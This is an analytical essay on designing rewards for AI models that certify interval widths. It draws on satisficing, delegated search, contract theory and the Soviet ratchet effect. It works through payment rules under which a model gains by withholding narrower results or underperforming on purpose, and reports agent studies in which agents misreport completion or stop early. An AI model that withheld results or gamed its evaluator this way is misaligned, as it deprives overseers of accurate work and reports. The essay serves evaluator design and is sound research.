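The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for searching until an option is good enough rather than the best. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025), a proposal for coordinating AI agents through payments, formalizes this by subtracting the cost of computation from the agent's payment. The agent then plans until the marginal gain no longer exceeds the marginal cost.

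### The stopping rule

Suppose that after c units of work a model can certify an interval of width

w = s + 0.15/c

where s is the sharp width. If s is 0.06, one unit of work gives a width of 0.21, two give 0.135, and no amount reaches 0.06 exactly. Each unit of work costs the model 1 in reward.

The first case is a linear bonus of 100 per unit of width removed. After c units of work, further work narrows the interval at a rate of 0.15/c², so the bonus grows by 15/c² per unit of work. This rate falls to 1 when c = √15, or 3.87, and the model stops there. The sharp width doesn't affect the stopping point because work doesn't change it.

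A logarithmic bonus of 10 × ln(1/w) rewards proportional narrowing, so the model earns it at a rate of 10 × (0.15/c²)/w, which depends on the sharp width. Setting this rate equal to 1 gives sc² + 0.15c = 1.5.

| Sharp width | Linear: units of work | Linear: submitted width | Logarithmic: units of work | Logarithmic: submitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 0.039 | 10 | 0.015 |
| 0.06 | 3.87 | 0.099 | 3.9 | 0.098 |
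| 0.2 | 3.87 | 0.239 | 2.4 | 0.263 |

When the evaluator does not know the sharp width, the linear bonus has an advantage because the model does the same amount of work on all three questions and leaves the same excess, 0.039. Quadrupling the rate to 400 doubles the work and halves the excess on all three. Under the logarithmic bonus, the model does four times as much work on the first question as on the last, and the evaluator cannot predict which questions will get more work. This suits an evaluator who cares about proportional narrowing, but if every hundredth of width is worth the same, the model works too long on the first question and too little on the last.

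The evaluator still can't infer the sharp width from the submitted one, because the speed of progress is also unknown. If the width were s + 0.6/c, a model rewarded with the linear bonus would stop after 7.7 units of work, with an interval 0.077 wider than the sharp one. A submitted width of 0.099 is therefore consistent with a sharp width of 0.06 at the first speed and 0.021 at the second.

Stopping early can be the right outcome. Suppose the sharp width is 0.06 and a model with a budget of ten units of computation has a reachable width of 0.075. If it submits 0.099, it still counts as withholding 0.024. But if the evaluator values narrowing at 100 per unit of width and computation at 1 per unit, removing that 0.024 would add 2.4 in value and use computation worth 6.1.

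Real progress is less smooth than 0.15/c. In the drug example, narrowing the interval from 0.21 to 0.06 requires combining the trial with the records of free choice, and work on that idea earns no reward until it succeeds. If it takes five units of work, the step earns a reward of 15 against a penalty of 5. A model that continues only when the next unit of work brings a gain will stop at 0.21.

In 1979, Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in which a searcher pays to try approaches with uncertain results and keeps only the best result. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) explains the solution. If an approach costs k to try and yields x with probability p, its index is x − k/p. The searcher tries approaches from the highest index down and stops when the best result so far exceeds every remaining index.

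Suppose each approach a model tries lowers its net reward by 1. One approach has a 20% chance of earning 15, and another has a 90% chance of earning 6. Their indices are 10 and 4.9, so the model should try the riskier approach first, although the safer one earns more on average. If it starts with the safer one and gets 6, it should still try the riskier one.

### What work costs a model

Working longer does not in itself lower a model's reward, so something else must give it a reason to stop. A developer can subtract a penalty for long answers. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) cites L1, a method by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck that uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons. A limit on time or text also gives a reason to stop if several questions share it, because work on one question leaves less for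 the others. With the linear bonus above, ten questions sharing 20 units get two units each, and moving a little work from one question to another lowers the first question's reward by 3.75 per unit. The shared limit therefore acts like a penalty of 3.75 per unit of work.

The training algorithm can unintentionally discourage longer reasoning. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, train models to write fast programs with a version of GRPO, the group-comparison method. Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. They argue that this gives long successful reasoning too little credit and long failures too little blame, so they divide by a fixed length instead. Even so, models rewarded for faster programs didn't reason noticeably longer than models rewarded only for correctness, so rewarding better solutions doesn't necessarily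 make a model search more.

A trained model doesn't have to calculate anything to follow the stopping rule. Training would push it toward the rule if its searches varied in length and the training questions resembled the later ones. Otherwise, the model may stop out of habit.

### Thresholds, caps and tolerances

An evaluator could instead give a fixed bonus of 10 for any valid interval no wider than 0.10. Reaching a width of 0.10 takes 0.15/(0.10 − s) units of work. The table compares the fixed bonus with the linear bonus and with a linear bonus that stops rising at that width.

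| Sharp width | Linear: units of work | Capped linear: units of work | Fixed bonus: units of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.06 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.09 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0 |

When the sharp width is 0, the model reaches the target of 0.10 quickly and gains nothing by continuing. When it is 0.09, reaching the target takes 15 units of work for a bonus of 10, so a model that can predict this never starts. Doubling the bonus would fix that case, but no bonus helps when the sharp width is 0.2, because the target is unreachable, and none makes the model narrow the interval below 0.10 on the easy question. Like the threshold, the cap removes the incentive to continue on easy questions, but it preserves the incentive on hard ones. The cap is most harmful when set at the best-known value, as in some of ThetaEvolve's settings, because it then removes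 the reward for setting a record.

A model that can't tell that a target is out of reach may keep searching instead of giving up. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies learners that keep trying neglected options until one meets a set satisfaction level. If the level is too high, they never settle on an option. An impossible width target could therefore lead a model to give up without searching or to use its whole budget.

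A solver tolerance is also a threshold, but it applies to the gap between the interval's width and a certified floor on that width. Duarte and colleagues' Autobounds can stop in this way. If the floor has reached the sharp width, a tolerance of 0.04 allows a width of 0.10 when the sharp width is 0.06 and 0.24 when it is 0.2. In the example, reaching either width takes 3.75 units of work, so the tolerance adapts to the question, which a fixed width can't do. This advantage disappears without a good floor. For the autocorrelation constant C, the floor is zero, so a tolerance of 0.04 just requires an interval a fifth as wide as the record.

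### Delegated search

Thresholds look better in a different problem, where the model has already searched but prefers not to submit its narrowest interval, perhaps because it favours short proofs. Kleinberg and Kleinberg study this as *delegated search*. An agent makes n independent attempts at a task and proposes one of the results to a principal, who can only accept or reject it and never sees the other attempts.

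The principal can always choose a threshold that secures, on average, at least half the value of the best attempt, however the agent's preferences differ from the principal's. If no two attempts tie, this threshold is the median value of the best of n attempts.

The proof orders the attempts by the agent's preference. The agent proposes its favourite acceptable attempt, which is the first in this order to clear the threshold. The problem is then the same as that of a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one. At least one attempt clears the median threshold half the time, so the principal gets the threshold value at least half the time. When an attempt clears the threshold, the chance that no other attempt does is at least a half, so the principal also gets, on average, at least half of the total value above the threshold, summed over all attempts. The best attempt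 is worth at most the threshold plus this total, so the principal gets at least half of the best attempt's value on average.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts, each producing an interval whose value to the evaluator is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best interval is worth 0.91 on average. If the shortest proofs give the widest intervals and the model submits the shortest proof, the evaluator gets 0.09 on average. The median threshold, 0.933, raises this to at least 0.47. A threshold of 0.7 raises it to at least 0.68, because at least one attempt clears it 97% of the time. The guarantee of one half holds for every possible distribution, so an evaluator that knows the distribution can do better.

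To choose the threshold, the evaluator needs to know the distribution of values and the number of attempts, but not the agent's preferences. If the evaluator sets 0.933 for ten attempts and the model makes only three, the model clears the threshold 19% of the time, and the evaluator gets about 0.18 on average instead of the 0.75 from taking the best of three. For intervals, the evaluator would need to know how often an attempt comes close to the sharp width. The evaluator can estimate this from trial runs, but training changes the distribution.

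When each attempt costs the agent something, the guarantee can fail altogether. *Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) gives an example, to which we add numbers here. An attempt costs the agent 0.1. Its result is worth 100 to the principal with probability 1% and, independently, 100 to the agent with probability 1%. If the principal accepts any result, the agent expects 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and makes the attempt. If the principal accepts only results worth 100 to itself, the agent expects 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09 and doesn't try.

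The principal may have to accept worthless results to get the agent to search at all. Bechtel and colleagues prove that, with n options, the principal's share of the ideal value can then shrink in proportion to 1/n. The principal can again secure a constant share if it can decide how to split the cost of each attempt with the agent. For a language model, this would mean not reducing its reward for computation it spends on approaches the evaluator wants it to try.

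### Linear pay when the model's options are unknown

In delegated search the evaluator can only say yes or no. A width bonus can also vary with the result, which makes it more like a contract. Economists have long wondered why real contracts so often pay a fixed share of the proceeds when theory recommends something more complicated. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll gave an answer that seems made for an evaluator who doesn't know what a model can do. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, states the theorem, whose premises are as follows:

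- The principal knows some of the agent's options, each with a cost and a distribution of results, but the agent may have others.
- The principal judges a contract by its worst case over all the options the agent might have.
- Results are never worth less than zero, and pay depends only on the result and is never negative.
- Both sides care only about averages.
- An agent who is indifferent picks the option that is better for the principal.
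- At least one known option is worth more than it costs.

Under these premises, no contract has a better worst case than the best linear one, which pays a fixed share of the result's value.

Suppose a known method narrows intervals by an amount worth 8 on half the questions and 24 on the other half, at a cost of 4 per question. The average value is 16, so an agent that gets half the value is left with an average of 8 − 4 = 4 per question. It will switch to an unknown method only if that also leaves it with at least 4. The agent's half must then be at least 4 before costs, so the new method must produce at least 8 in value, and the principal keeps at least 4.

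Suppose the principal pays 13.86 for any result worth at least 24, which is the best fixed payment at that threshold. The known method leaves the agent with 2.93. An unforeseen shortcut might cost nothing, reach 24 on slightly more than 21% of questions and produce nothing on the rest. It would leave the agent with slightly more than the known method does, so the agent would switch and the principal's average gain would fall to 2.14. With a threshold of 8, the best fixed payment guarantees the principal only 0.69. Linear pay prevents this because the agent can't gain without the principal gaining too.

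Carroll's theorem requires pay to be linear in what the principal values, which may not be width. If decision cut-offs are spread evenly, value depends on squared width, so the bonus should too. Once an interval settles a treatment decision, narrowing it further adds no value and earns no bonus. An evaluator who cites Carroll to justify a bonus linear in width also has to argue that width measures the value to the principal.

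Two other premises of Carroll's theorem fit training badly. The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes its average payoff, but models trained for the best of many answers, as in TTT-Discover, aren't optimized only for the average. It also assumes that the principal loses what it pays. A reward in training is just a number, so the evaluator has no reason to keep a share and could set the bonus equal to the full value of the narrowing. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that the agent then picks the option with the largest value minus cost.

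Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, reaches the same conclusion when the principal instead knows the average result of each level of effort but not how results vary around it. Linear pay depends only on the average, so the variation can't hurt the principal. Zuo proves that linear pay remains best in the worst case when the agent divides its effort among several tasks, with a separate rate for each. For intervals, the premise that the averages are known is harder to accept than Carroll's premise, because an evaluator who knew the average width for every amount of work would already know roughly where the widths level off.

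When the principal knows the agent's options and their costs, a linear contract can earn the principal less than other contracts. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, an agent can do nothing, pay 1 for a result equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, or pay 2 to raise the chance of the 7 to five sixths. The best linear contract leaves the principal 3 on average, while paying the agent 3 for the top result and nothing otherwise leaves 3.5. When the agent has n options, the best linear contract may earn as little as 1/n of what the optimal contract earns. Novikov reports that a Russian school of control theory, which usually assumes that the principal knows the agent's costs, found no general advantage in linear pay over step-shaped schemes. Whether a threshold or a linear bonus works better therefore depends largely on how much the evaluator knows.

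When the evaluator has to find the right rate by trial, mistakes also do less harm under linear pay. In the same example, a 50% share makes the agent choose the most costly option and leaves the principal 3. Raising the share to 51% reduces the principal's payoff only to 2.94, but lowering it to 49% makes the agent switch to the cheaper option and reduces the payoff to 2.04. An evaluator who is unsure of the right rate should therefore err toward a higher one.

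### A threshold that beat a graded reward

Chambon and colleagues' experiments on fast code are the best direct evidence for thresholds. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, on about 1,000 programming problems with many human solutions each. One reward was a threshold, or *gate*, that gave 1 to a program if it was correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions, and −1 otherwise. The graded rewards gave incorrect programs −1 and gave correct programs a score that rose with their speed. The table shows how often the trained model's programs were correct, and how often they were also among the fastest 30% or 10%.

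| Reward for speed | Correct (%) | Correct, fastest 30% (%) | Correct, fastest 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same tests | 46.9 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Average running time | 43.1 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Graded rank, correct programs score 0 to 1 | 47.6 | 12.7 | 4.2 |
| Graded rank, correct programs score 0.5 to 1 | 46.4 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Gate at fastest 80% | 46.2 | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Gate at fastest 50% | 46.2 | 18.4 | 5.7 |
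| Gate at fastest 30% | 46.2 | 19.1 | 6.0 |

The gate at 30% beat the best continuous reward by 6.4 points on its own criterion, far more than the variation between training runs. It also did better on the stricter criterion, so the model did not just learn to clear the gate and stop. The failures follow the pattern of the interval example. A gate at 80% was too easy and did little better than having no speed reward. Strict time limits on individual tests lowered correctness. They also left so many groups of answers with identical rewards that Chambon and colleagues ended those runs early.

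Chambon and colleagues suspect that coarse rewards work better because they filter out timing noise. The same program can take a different time on each run, and a continuous reward changes with every fluctuation. A reward that sorted programs into speed classes scored 18.6, almost the same as the gate, which supports their explanation.

Reward size may also matter. The rewards for programs at the 25th and 45th percentiles differ by 0.2 under the wider graded reward and by 2 under the gate at 30%. Narrowing the graded reward's range made the results worse, which also fits this explanation. On a larger model, the gate's lead over speed classes was again small, and Chambon and colleagues didn't test a continuous reward there.

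These results contradict any general claim that thresholds are worse for training, but they apply only partly to intervals. A checker calculates a width exactly, so there is no timing noise to filter. The model in these experiments also wrote each program in one go without measuring its speed, so it could not detect when it had cleared the gate and had reason to aim well beyond it. A model can calculate an interval's width before submitting it and stop exactly at the target. The gate in the experiments also relied on a set of human solutions to every problem, which showed what speeds were achievable. Few interval questions have a similar set, though an evaluator could set a gate from the widths of many earlier attempts.

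### When language-model agents stop

Several studies from 2026 record when AI agents stop working on tasks with no natural end, though none of them rewards interval widths. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each and no pass mark. In 91% of attempts, the agent chose to submit its work before time ran out. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 95% of its time, Claude Fable 5.2 used 86%, Claude Opus 5.5 used 75%, and Inkling, the weakest model, used 8%.

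An agent that leaves time unused has not necessarily stopped too soon. Fable 5.2 had the best score, 54.6% against Astra's 44.2%, while using less of its time. But all six models that Cole and colleagues tested at different time limits scored higher with more time. On five tasks, doubling the limit raised the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 10 points. On two of these tasks, though, an extra hour in a new run added only half a point.

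The Claude models used about the same share of their time limit before stopping, whatever the limit was. Under the stopping rule, a model that weighs gains against a fixed penalty for work would instead stop after the same number of hours whether the limit was 8 or 16. These models seem to use the limit to judge how much work the task deserves.

*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) had agents write programs to play games, with no stated budget and no clock. Agents stopped somewhat early if their own tests showed that the game was solved. Otherwise, they stopped after reading and writing an amount of text that depended mostly on the model, from about 102,000 tokens (word fragments) for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's typical amount hardly changed from game to game, although individual sessions varied two- to threefold.

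Stopping early did little harm on the simplest game, since the strongest models reached nine tenths of their final score within the first two fifths of a session. In *KernelShift* (2026), where agents sped up low-level code, most of the improvement also came early, in the first 40 tool calls, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still 23–25% better after 100 calls than after 40.

Some decisions to stop are hard to justify by any calculation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents each left more than half of its budget for model calls unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The study suggests that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from human data.

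A model's claim that it has finished may also be unreliable. *CompressionBench* (2026) told agents to keep compressing language models until time ran out. In 17 of 36 runs, the agent declared the task complete and then changed its solution.

Agents can also go on too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stopped searching a source even after judging five of its results useless. When given a stated budget, most of the models tested kept going until the deadline.

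None of these studies varied the reward for a better result, so we can't tell from them how much a width bonus would change the habit. In the example, where the excess width after c units of work is 0.15/c, a model that always does three units of work ends with an excess of 0.05. On a question where progress is ten times slower, the same amount of work leaves an excess of 0.5. A steeper bonus would change this only if the model sometimes worked longer during training, because training can't reinforce longer searches that never occur.

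## How paying for records can reward holding back

A model may submit a wide interval because searching for a narrower one takes work. It may also have a narrower interval ready but earn more by submitting it later. This can happen when the evaluator compares each new interval with the record, because a narrow interval submitted today leaves less room for improvement tomorrow. Economists call the general problem the *ratchet effect*, in which a capable worker gains by hiding ability because good results raise the next target.

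### Targets in Soviet planning

The effect became well known through studies of Soviet factories. As Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (2014), a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one in later years, so its manager had less reason to produce more now. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's choice as a trade-off between a higher reward now and harder targets later.

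Suppose a factory earns a bonus of 1 for each unit it produces above its target, and each year the target moves 30% of the way towards the latest output. One extra unit this year earns 1 but raises next year's target by 0.3, the following year's by 0.21, and so on. These increases reduce later bonuses by a total of 1, so a manager who cares about future bonuses as much as present ones gains nothing from the extra unit. If the manager discounts the future at 10% a year, the later losses come to 0.75, leaving a net gain of 0.25.

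Economists have disagreed about how often planners behaved this way. In 1980, David Granick used statistics to argue that Soviet planners did not raise targets after good results. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replied that Granick's own Soviet sources show the opposite, and that East German planners adjusted targets partly in response to performance. In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton calculated that the output that would bring managers the most bonus over time was typically, but not always, below the factory's full capacity.

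The ratchet effect is also easy to mismeasure. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers surveyed each year from 2011 to 2019, shows that earlier tests could find the effect where there was none. It instead tests whether managers think good results make their next target harder to reach, since a higher target may not be a harder one. Likewise, a narrower reference width does not punish a model that has improved by as much.

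### A bonus for accurate promises

Soviet factories also had a reason to understate their ability before the year began, in order to get an easy target. In 1971 the government introduced a bonus scheme meant to stop this. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed it five years later. The planners proposed a tentative target and bonus, and the enterprise could then choose a higher or lower target for itself:

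planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (own target − tentative target)

final bonus = planned bonus + α × (result − own target), if the result reached the target

final bonus = planned bonus − γ × (own target − result), if it fell short

Under the official rules, α is at least 30% below β, and γ is at least 30% above β.

For intervals, suppose the tentative target is a width of 0.21 with a bonus of 10, and α, β and γ are 0.7, 1 and 1.3 per hundredth of width. A model that can reach 0.06 earns 10 + 15 = 25 if it promises and submits 0.06. If it promises only 0.21 and submits 0.06, it earns 10 + 0.7 × 15 = 20.5. If it promises 0.03 and submits 0.06, it earns 10 + 18 − 1.3 × 3 = 24.1. An accurate promise earns the most because each hundredth of improvement left out of the promise earns α instead of the larger β, and each hundredth promised but not delivered adds β but subtracts the larger γ.

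A model that is unsure what it will find should choose the target so that

probability of reaching it = (γ − β)/(γ − α)

With the numbers above this is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the model promises a width that it has an even chance of reaching. The evaluator can raise γ to get promises that the model is more likely to keep. A high γ also discourages stopping early, since a model about to miss its target will keep working as long as the penalty outweighs the extra work.

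Weitzman thought planners needed targets because one factory's output is another's input. Without that dependence, he thought, they could just pay for results. Evaluators of intervals rarely have that problem, although promised widths could help them decide which questions to give more computation. The larger limitation is that his analysis covers a single period. Weitzman left out the ratchet, which he called "very messy", and expected it to be milder under the new scheme because planners were supposed to fix the numbers for five years at a time. According to lecture notes by Grigoriadis, the scheme failed in practice because planners raised the next target anyway.

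### Paying for each improvement

A record is also a target that changes with performance. Suppose the record width on the drug question is 0.49, a model can already reach 0.06, and there are two rounds. The reward is the fraction of the record's width that a new interval removes. If the model submits 0.06 in the first round, it earns 1 − 0.06/0.49 = 0.88 and cannot improve on that width in the second. If it submits 0.21 first, it earns 1 − 0.21/0.49 = 0.57, and then submitting 0.06 earns 1 − 0.06/0.21 = 0.71, for a total of 1.29. Withholding the narrower interval for a round therefore increases the model's total reward by almost half.

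The table compares this payment with four others. B is the record at the time and w is the new width.

| Payment | Formula | 0.06 at once | 0.21, then 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction removed | 1 − w/B | 0.88 | 1.29 |
| Logarithm | ln(B/w) | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Width removed | B − w | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Ratio | B/w − 1 | 7.17 | 3.83 |
| Fixed prize | 1 per record | 1 | 2 |

The logarithm gives equal totals because ln(B/w) is ln B − ln w. The first reward is ln 0.49 − ln 0.21 and the second is ln 0.21 − ln 0.06. The intermediate width cancels, so the total is ln 0.49 − ln 0.06 whatever the model submits in between. The intermediate width also cancels when the reward is the width removed. It doesn't cancel under the fraction rule, because the evaluator divides the first improvement by 0.49 but the second by 0.21, the smaller width set by the first submission.

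When an evaluator pays for the width removed, the total depends on the question's units, as with any reward based on raw width. An evaluator who wants to avoid this can make the payment depend only on the ratio B/w. The payments for narrowing by a factor of 2 and then by a factor of 3 must then add up to the payment for narrowing by a factor of 6. Among payments that never fall as the ratio rises, only a constant multiple of the logarithm has this property for all factors.

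More rounds make the fraction rule worse. A model that goes from 0.49 to 0.06 in ten steps, each shrinking the width by the same proportion, earns 1.89. As the steps get smaller, the total approaches 2.10, which the logarithm gives for the same reduction in a single step.

The ratio rule causes the opposite problem because it rewards one large improvement more than several small ones. Suppose a model has found an interval of width 0.21 and expects to find one of width 0.06 in the next round. Submitting both would earn 1.33 + 2.5 = 3.83, while submitting only the second would earn 7.17. If the model withholds the first interval, the evaluator goes without it for a round, and never gets it if the search for the narrower one fails.

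A fixed prize per record is the easiest payment to exploit, because it ignores the size of the improvement. A model that narrows an interval by 0.001 at a time can claim 430 prizes as the width falls from 0.49 to 0.06. On the autocorrelation constant C, the latest reduction in the upper bound, 0.000115, would have earned as much as Kim and Pilanci's increase of 0.0137 in the lower bound. The evaluator could require each record to be at least 10% narrower than the one before, but the model could still claim 19 prizes for the same total reduction instead of one. A model with a 5% improvement would also have a reason to hold it back until it had found more.

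The logarithm removes the gain from delay without penalizing it. A model that discounts later rewards slightly would submit 0.06 at once. Under the fraction rule, it would do so only if it discounted a reward in the second round to less than 43% of the same reward in the first.

### Records that affect other questions

So far the model has had only one question to answer, and it needs to find each interval only once, whereas a factory with a higher target has to work harder every year. But when a record on one question sets the reference width for others, the model has the same problem as the factory.

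Suppose a model answers three similar drug questions and can reach a width of 0.06 on each. The evaluator gives a reward of ln(R/w), where w is the submitted width and R is the reference width. R starts at 0.49 for all three questions, but the width submitted on the first becomes R for the other two. The model submits 0.06 on those two, whatever it submits on the first.

| Width submitted on the first question | First question | Second | Third | Total |
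|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.10 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 |
| 0.21 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.35 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 4.20 |

Narrowing the first interval by some factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the model's reward, then subtracts the same amount on every later question that inherits the reference. The two amounts cancel if only one question inherits it, but with more than one, the model gets the most reward by showing no progress on the first question.

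An evaluator could move the reference only part of the way. If it moves a fifth of the distance on the logarithmic scale, the model's reward on each later question falls by a fifth of what it earned on the first. The model then has a reason to withhold only if more than five later questions use the moved reference.

Evaluators could easily create this situation by accident. A model that combines the trial with the records of free choice reveals a formula that works on any question with both kinds of data. An evaluator might sensibly make this formula the standard method, which would lower the reference for all such questions. An evaluator who estimates sharp widths from past submissions would lower the reference without deciding to change anything.

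### Promising not to move the reference

The most direct remedy is to fix every reference width before the first submission. Suppose the evaluator keeps the reference at 0.49 in both rounds and rewards each submission by the fraction of that width it removes, whether or not the submission is new. A model that submits 0.06 twice earns 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76, while one that submits 0.21 and then 0.06 earns 0.57 + 0.88 = 1.45, so holding back now lowers the total reward.

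If the payment is real prize money, the evaluator pays twice for the same interval. If it is a training reward, rewarding the interval twice costs no money, but the signal for new progress may become weak. With the fraction rule and a fixed reference of 0.49, narrowing the interval from 0.06 to 0.05 raises the reward by 0.02. If the evaluator updated the reference to 0.06, the same narrowing would raise the reward by 0.17. An evaluator therefore has a good reason to break the promise. The logarithmic bonus removes much of that reason because it rises by 0.18 with either reference.

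Economists have studied planners who give in to this kind of temptation. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, object that earlier models assumed a scheme fixed in advance, though most planners don't commit to one. In their model, a firm's productivity is either high or low, and only the firm knows which. The planner sets a bonus, sees the output and then sets a new bonus for the second period. A highly productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it may produce less in the first period to hide its productivity. To persuade it to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to offer a first-period scheme that would be too generous if there were only one period.

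The planner in this model limits what it pays the firm because each rouble has a social cost. Without that cost, it could pay the firm the full value of its output in both periods and would have no reason to revise the scheme. The evaluator in a training run is much closer to the case without a social cost, so a promise not to revise the scheme should be easier to keep in training than in a prize competition.

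Freixas and colleagues assume that the firm knows how productive it is. A model that produces intervals may have no more information than the evaluator about how narrow they could be. Bhaskar studies a case like this, where neither the employer nor the worker is sure how hard a job is. If the worker secretly makes less effort, the results are worse, so the employer concludes that the job is hard and offers better terms for the next period. The worker knows that low effort caused the poor results, and so expects to do well under those terms.

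To prevent this, the employer has to reward results more steeply in the first period. But steep rewards encourage the worker to work too hard, since the worker collects more now and can quit if the employer decides the job is easy and offers worse terms. Bhaskar proves that, in his basic two-period model, no payment scheme makes an intermediate level of effort the worker's best choice.

The second half of the argument doesn't apply to a model in training, because the model cannot quit. The first half still applies, because a short search that ends with a wide interval looks like evidence of a hard question. Bhaskar finds that a binding long-term contract solves the problem if both sides can commit to it. He also notes Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's objection that such commitments are hard to keep because both sides will probably want to change them later.

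An evaluator can make a commitment more credible by publishing the reference widths and the scoring program before the first round, much as Chi and colleagues finalized their scorer before running any agents. Publishing them doesn't bind whoever designs the next competition or training run.

### Several models

If other models are working on the same question, a model that waits risks losing the later payment. Under the fraction rule, a model that submits 0.21 first earns 0.57 for certain, but it earns another 0.71 only if nobody else submits 0.06 in the meantime. It does better to submit 0.06 at once if the chance of being beaten is above 57%. Under the logarithm rule, the two totals are equal, so any chance of being beaten makes it better to submit 0.06 at once.

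Experiments with people support this remedy. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, had participants play firms and workers over several periods. Ratchet effects were substantial without competition and nearly disappeared with it, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

Bhaskar cites workplace studies from 1931 onwards in which workers protected themselves by agreeing informally to keep output low and punishing colleagues who produced more. Copies of one language model share the same training, so they may all withhold results for the same reason without needing to agree. Models from different developers are less likely to all withhold, but using them means the evaluator pays for several searches for the same interval.

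Having many agents can also help by making promises of later rewards more credible. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) studies an employer with a large number of workers, some of whom can produce at low cost. The employer's contracts bind for only one period, so it can promise a low-cost worker good terms in later periods but may break the promise once the worker has revealed the low cost. Little deters the employer from doing this when it has one worker, but when it has many, they all see the broken promise, and those who have not yet revealed their costs never will.

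The employer therefore keeps its promises as long as what it still expects to learn is worth more than the cost of keeping them. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that, if everyone is patient enough, the employer's best scheme then leads all low-cost workers to reveal themselves, a few at a time. Otherwise, none of them do. The gradual pace matters because an employer with nothing left to learn would have no reason to keep its word.

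Each worker who comes forward gets generous terms for several periods, and after that the employer takes all the surplus. The employer would prefer to pay the whole reward immediately, so that it had no promise to keep, but then a high-cost worker could claim to be a low-cost one, take the money and leave. This fraud is impossible with intervals, because a model can't submit a valid certificate for a width of 0.06 unless it has one. An evaluator can therefore give the full reward on submission, and it relies far less on being trusted than the employer does.

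The threat to stop revealing information is harder to transfer because it requires models that learn how the evaluator treated other models and respond by withholding information. An evaluator is unlikely to want to train models to do that, even if it made the evaluator's promises more credible.

### Evidence that a model can hide but not fake

A certificate for a narrower interval is what economists call *hard evidence*, because its holder can hide it but cannot forge it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people may reveal hard evidence even when they are not obliged to. Suppose a seller's batteries last 1, 2, 3 or 4 hours with equal probability, and the seller can publish a certified test or say nothing. Buyers pay 1 for each hour of battery life they expect.

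If buyers assume that sellers who publish no test have average batteries, they pay those sellers 2.5. Sellers whose batteries last 3 or 4 hours then do better to publish. The remaining batteries last 1 or 2 hours and average 1.5, so sellers with 2-hour batteries publish too. That leaves only the 1-hour batteries, so buyers who see no test can safely assume the battery lasts 1 hour.

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this reasoning fails if the seller may have no evidence to show. If half the sellers never tested their batteries, and buyers can't tell which ones, a seller with a bad result can pass as untested. When tested sellers hide results of 1 and 2 hours, silent sellers' batteries last 2.17 hours on average. Sellers with those results would get less by publishing, so they stay silent, and only sellers with 3 or 4 hours reveal their results.

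Under the ratchet effect, a model has a reason to hide a narrow interval, because submitting it leads the evaluator to set harder references. Suppose a model can reach a width of 0.06 on half of its first questions and only 0.21 on the other half. The evaluator uses the width it thinks the model can reach as the reference for similar questions later. If it assumes that every submission of 0.21 hides a 0.06, it sets the reference at 0.06. The model then gains nothing by hiding the narrower interval, so it might as well submit it and collect the bonus. But where 0.21 was the best the model could do, another interval of that width on a similar question later scores ln(0.06/0.21) = −1.25 instead of 0.

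Suppose a less suspicious evaluator knows that half of these submissions hide a narrower interval, so it sets the reference at the average, 0.135. Compared with revealing its interval, a model that hid one of width 0.06 loses 1.25 on the first question and gains 0.81 on each later one, so it gains overall if there are at least two later questions. A model that hid nothing loses 0.44 on each later question. The evaluator cannot treat both models fairly, because both submitted the same interval.

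A seller with a good battery can avoid suspicion by publishing the test. A model would have to prove that it isn't withholding a narrower interval. It can sometimes do this by proving a certified floor equal to the width it submitted, which shows that no narrower interval exists. But if a narrower interval exists and the model failed to find it, no certificate can prove that the model failed to find it rather than withheld it. On C, the certified floor is always zero, so even a model that had searched perfectly could not clear itself this way.

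### Whether training creates the incentive

A firm or seller in these theories looks ahead and adds up its gains over several periods. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to maximize such a total. It reinforces an answer according to the reward for its episode, the single attempt that produced it. In the two-round example, a first-round answer of 0.06 receives a reward of 0.88 and one of 0.21 receives 0.57, so training favours the narrower answer. The lower reward in the second round comes from a separate episode and doesn't count against the earlier answer.

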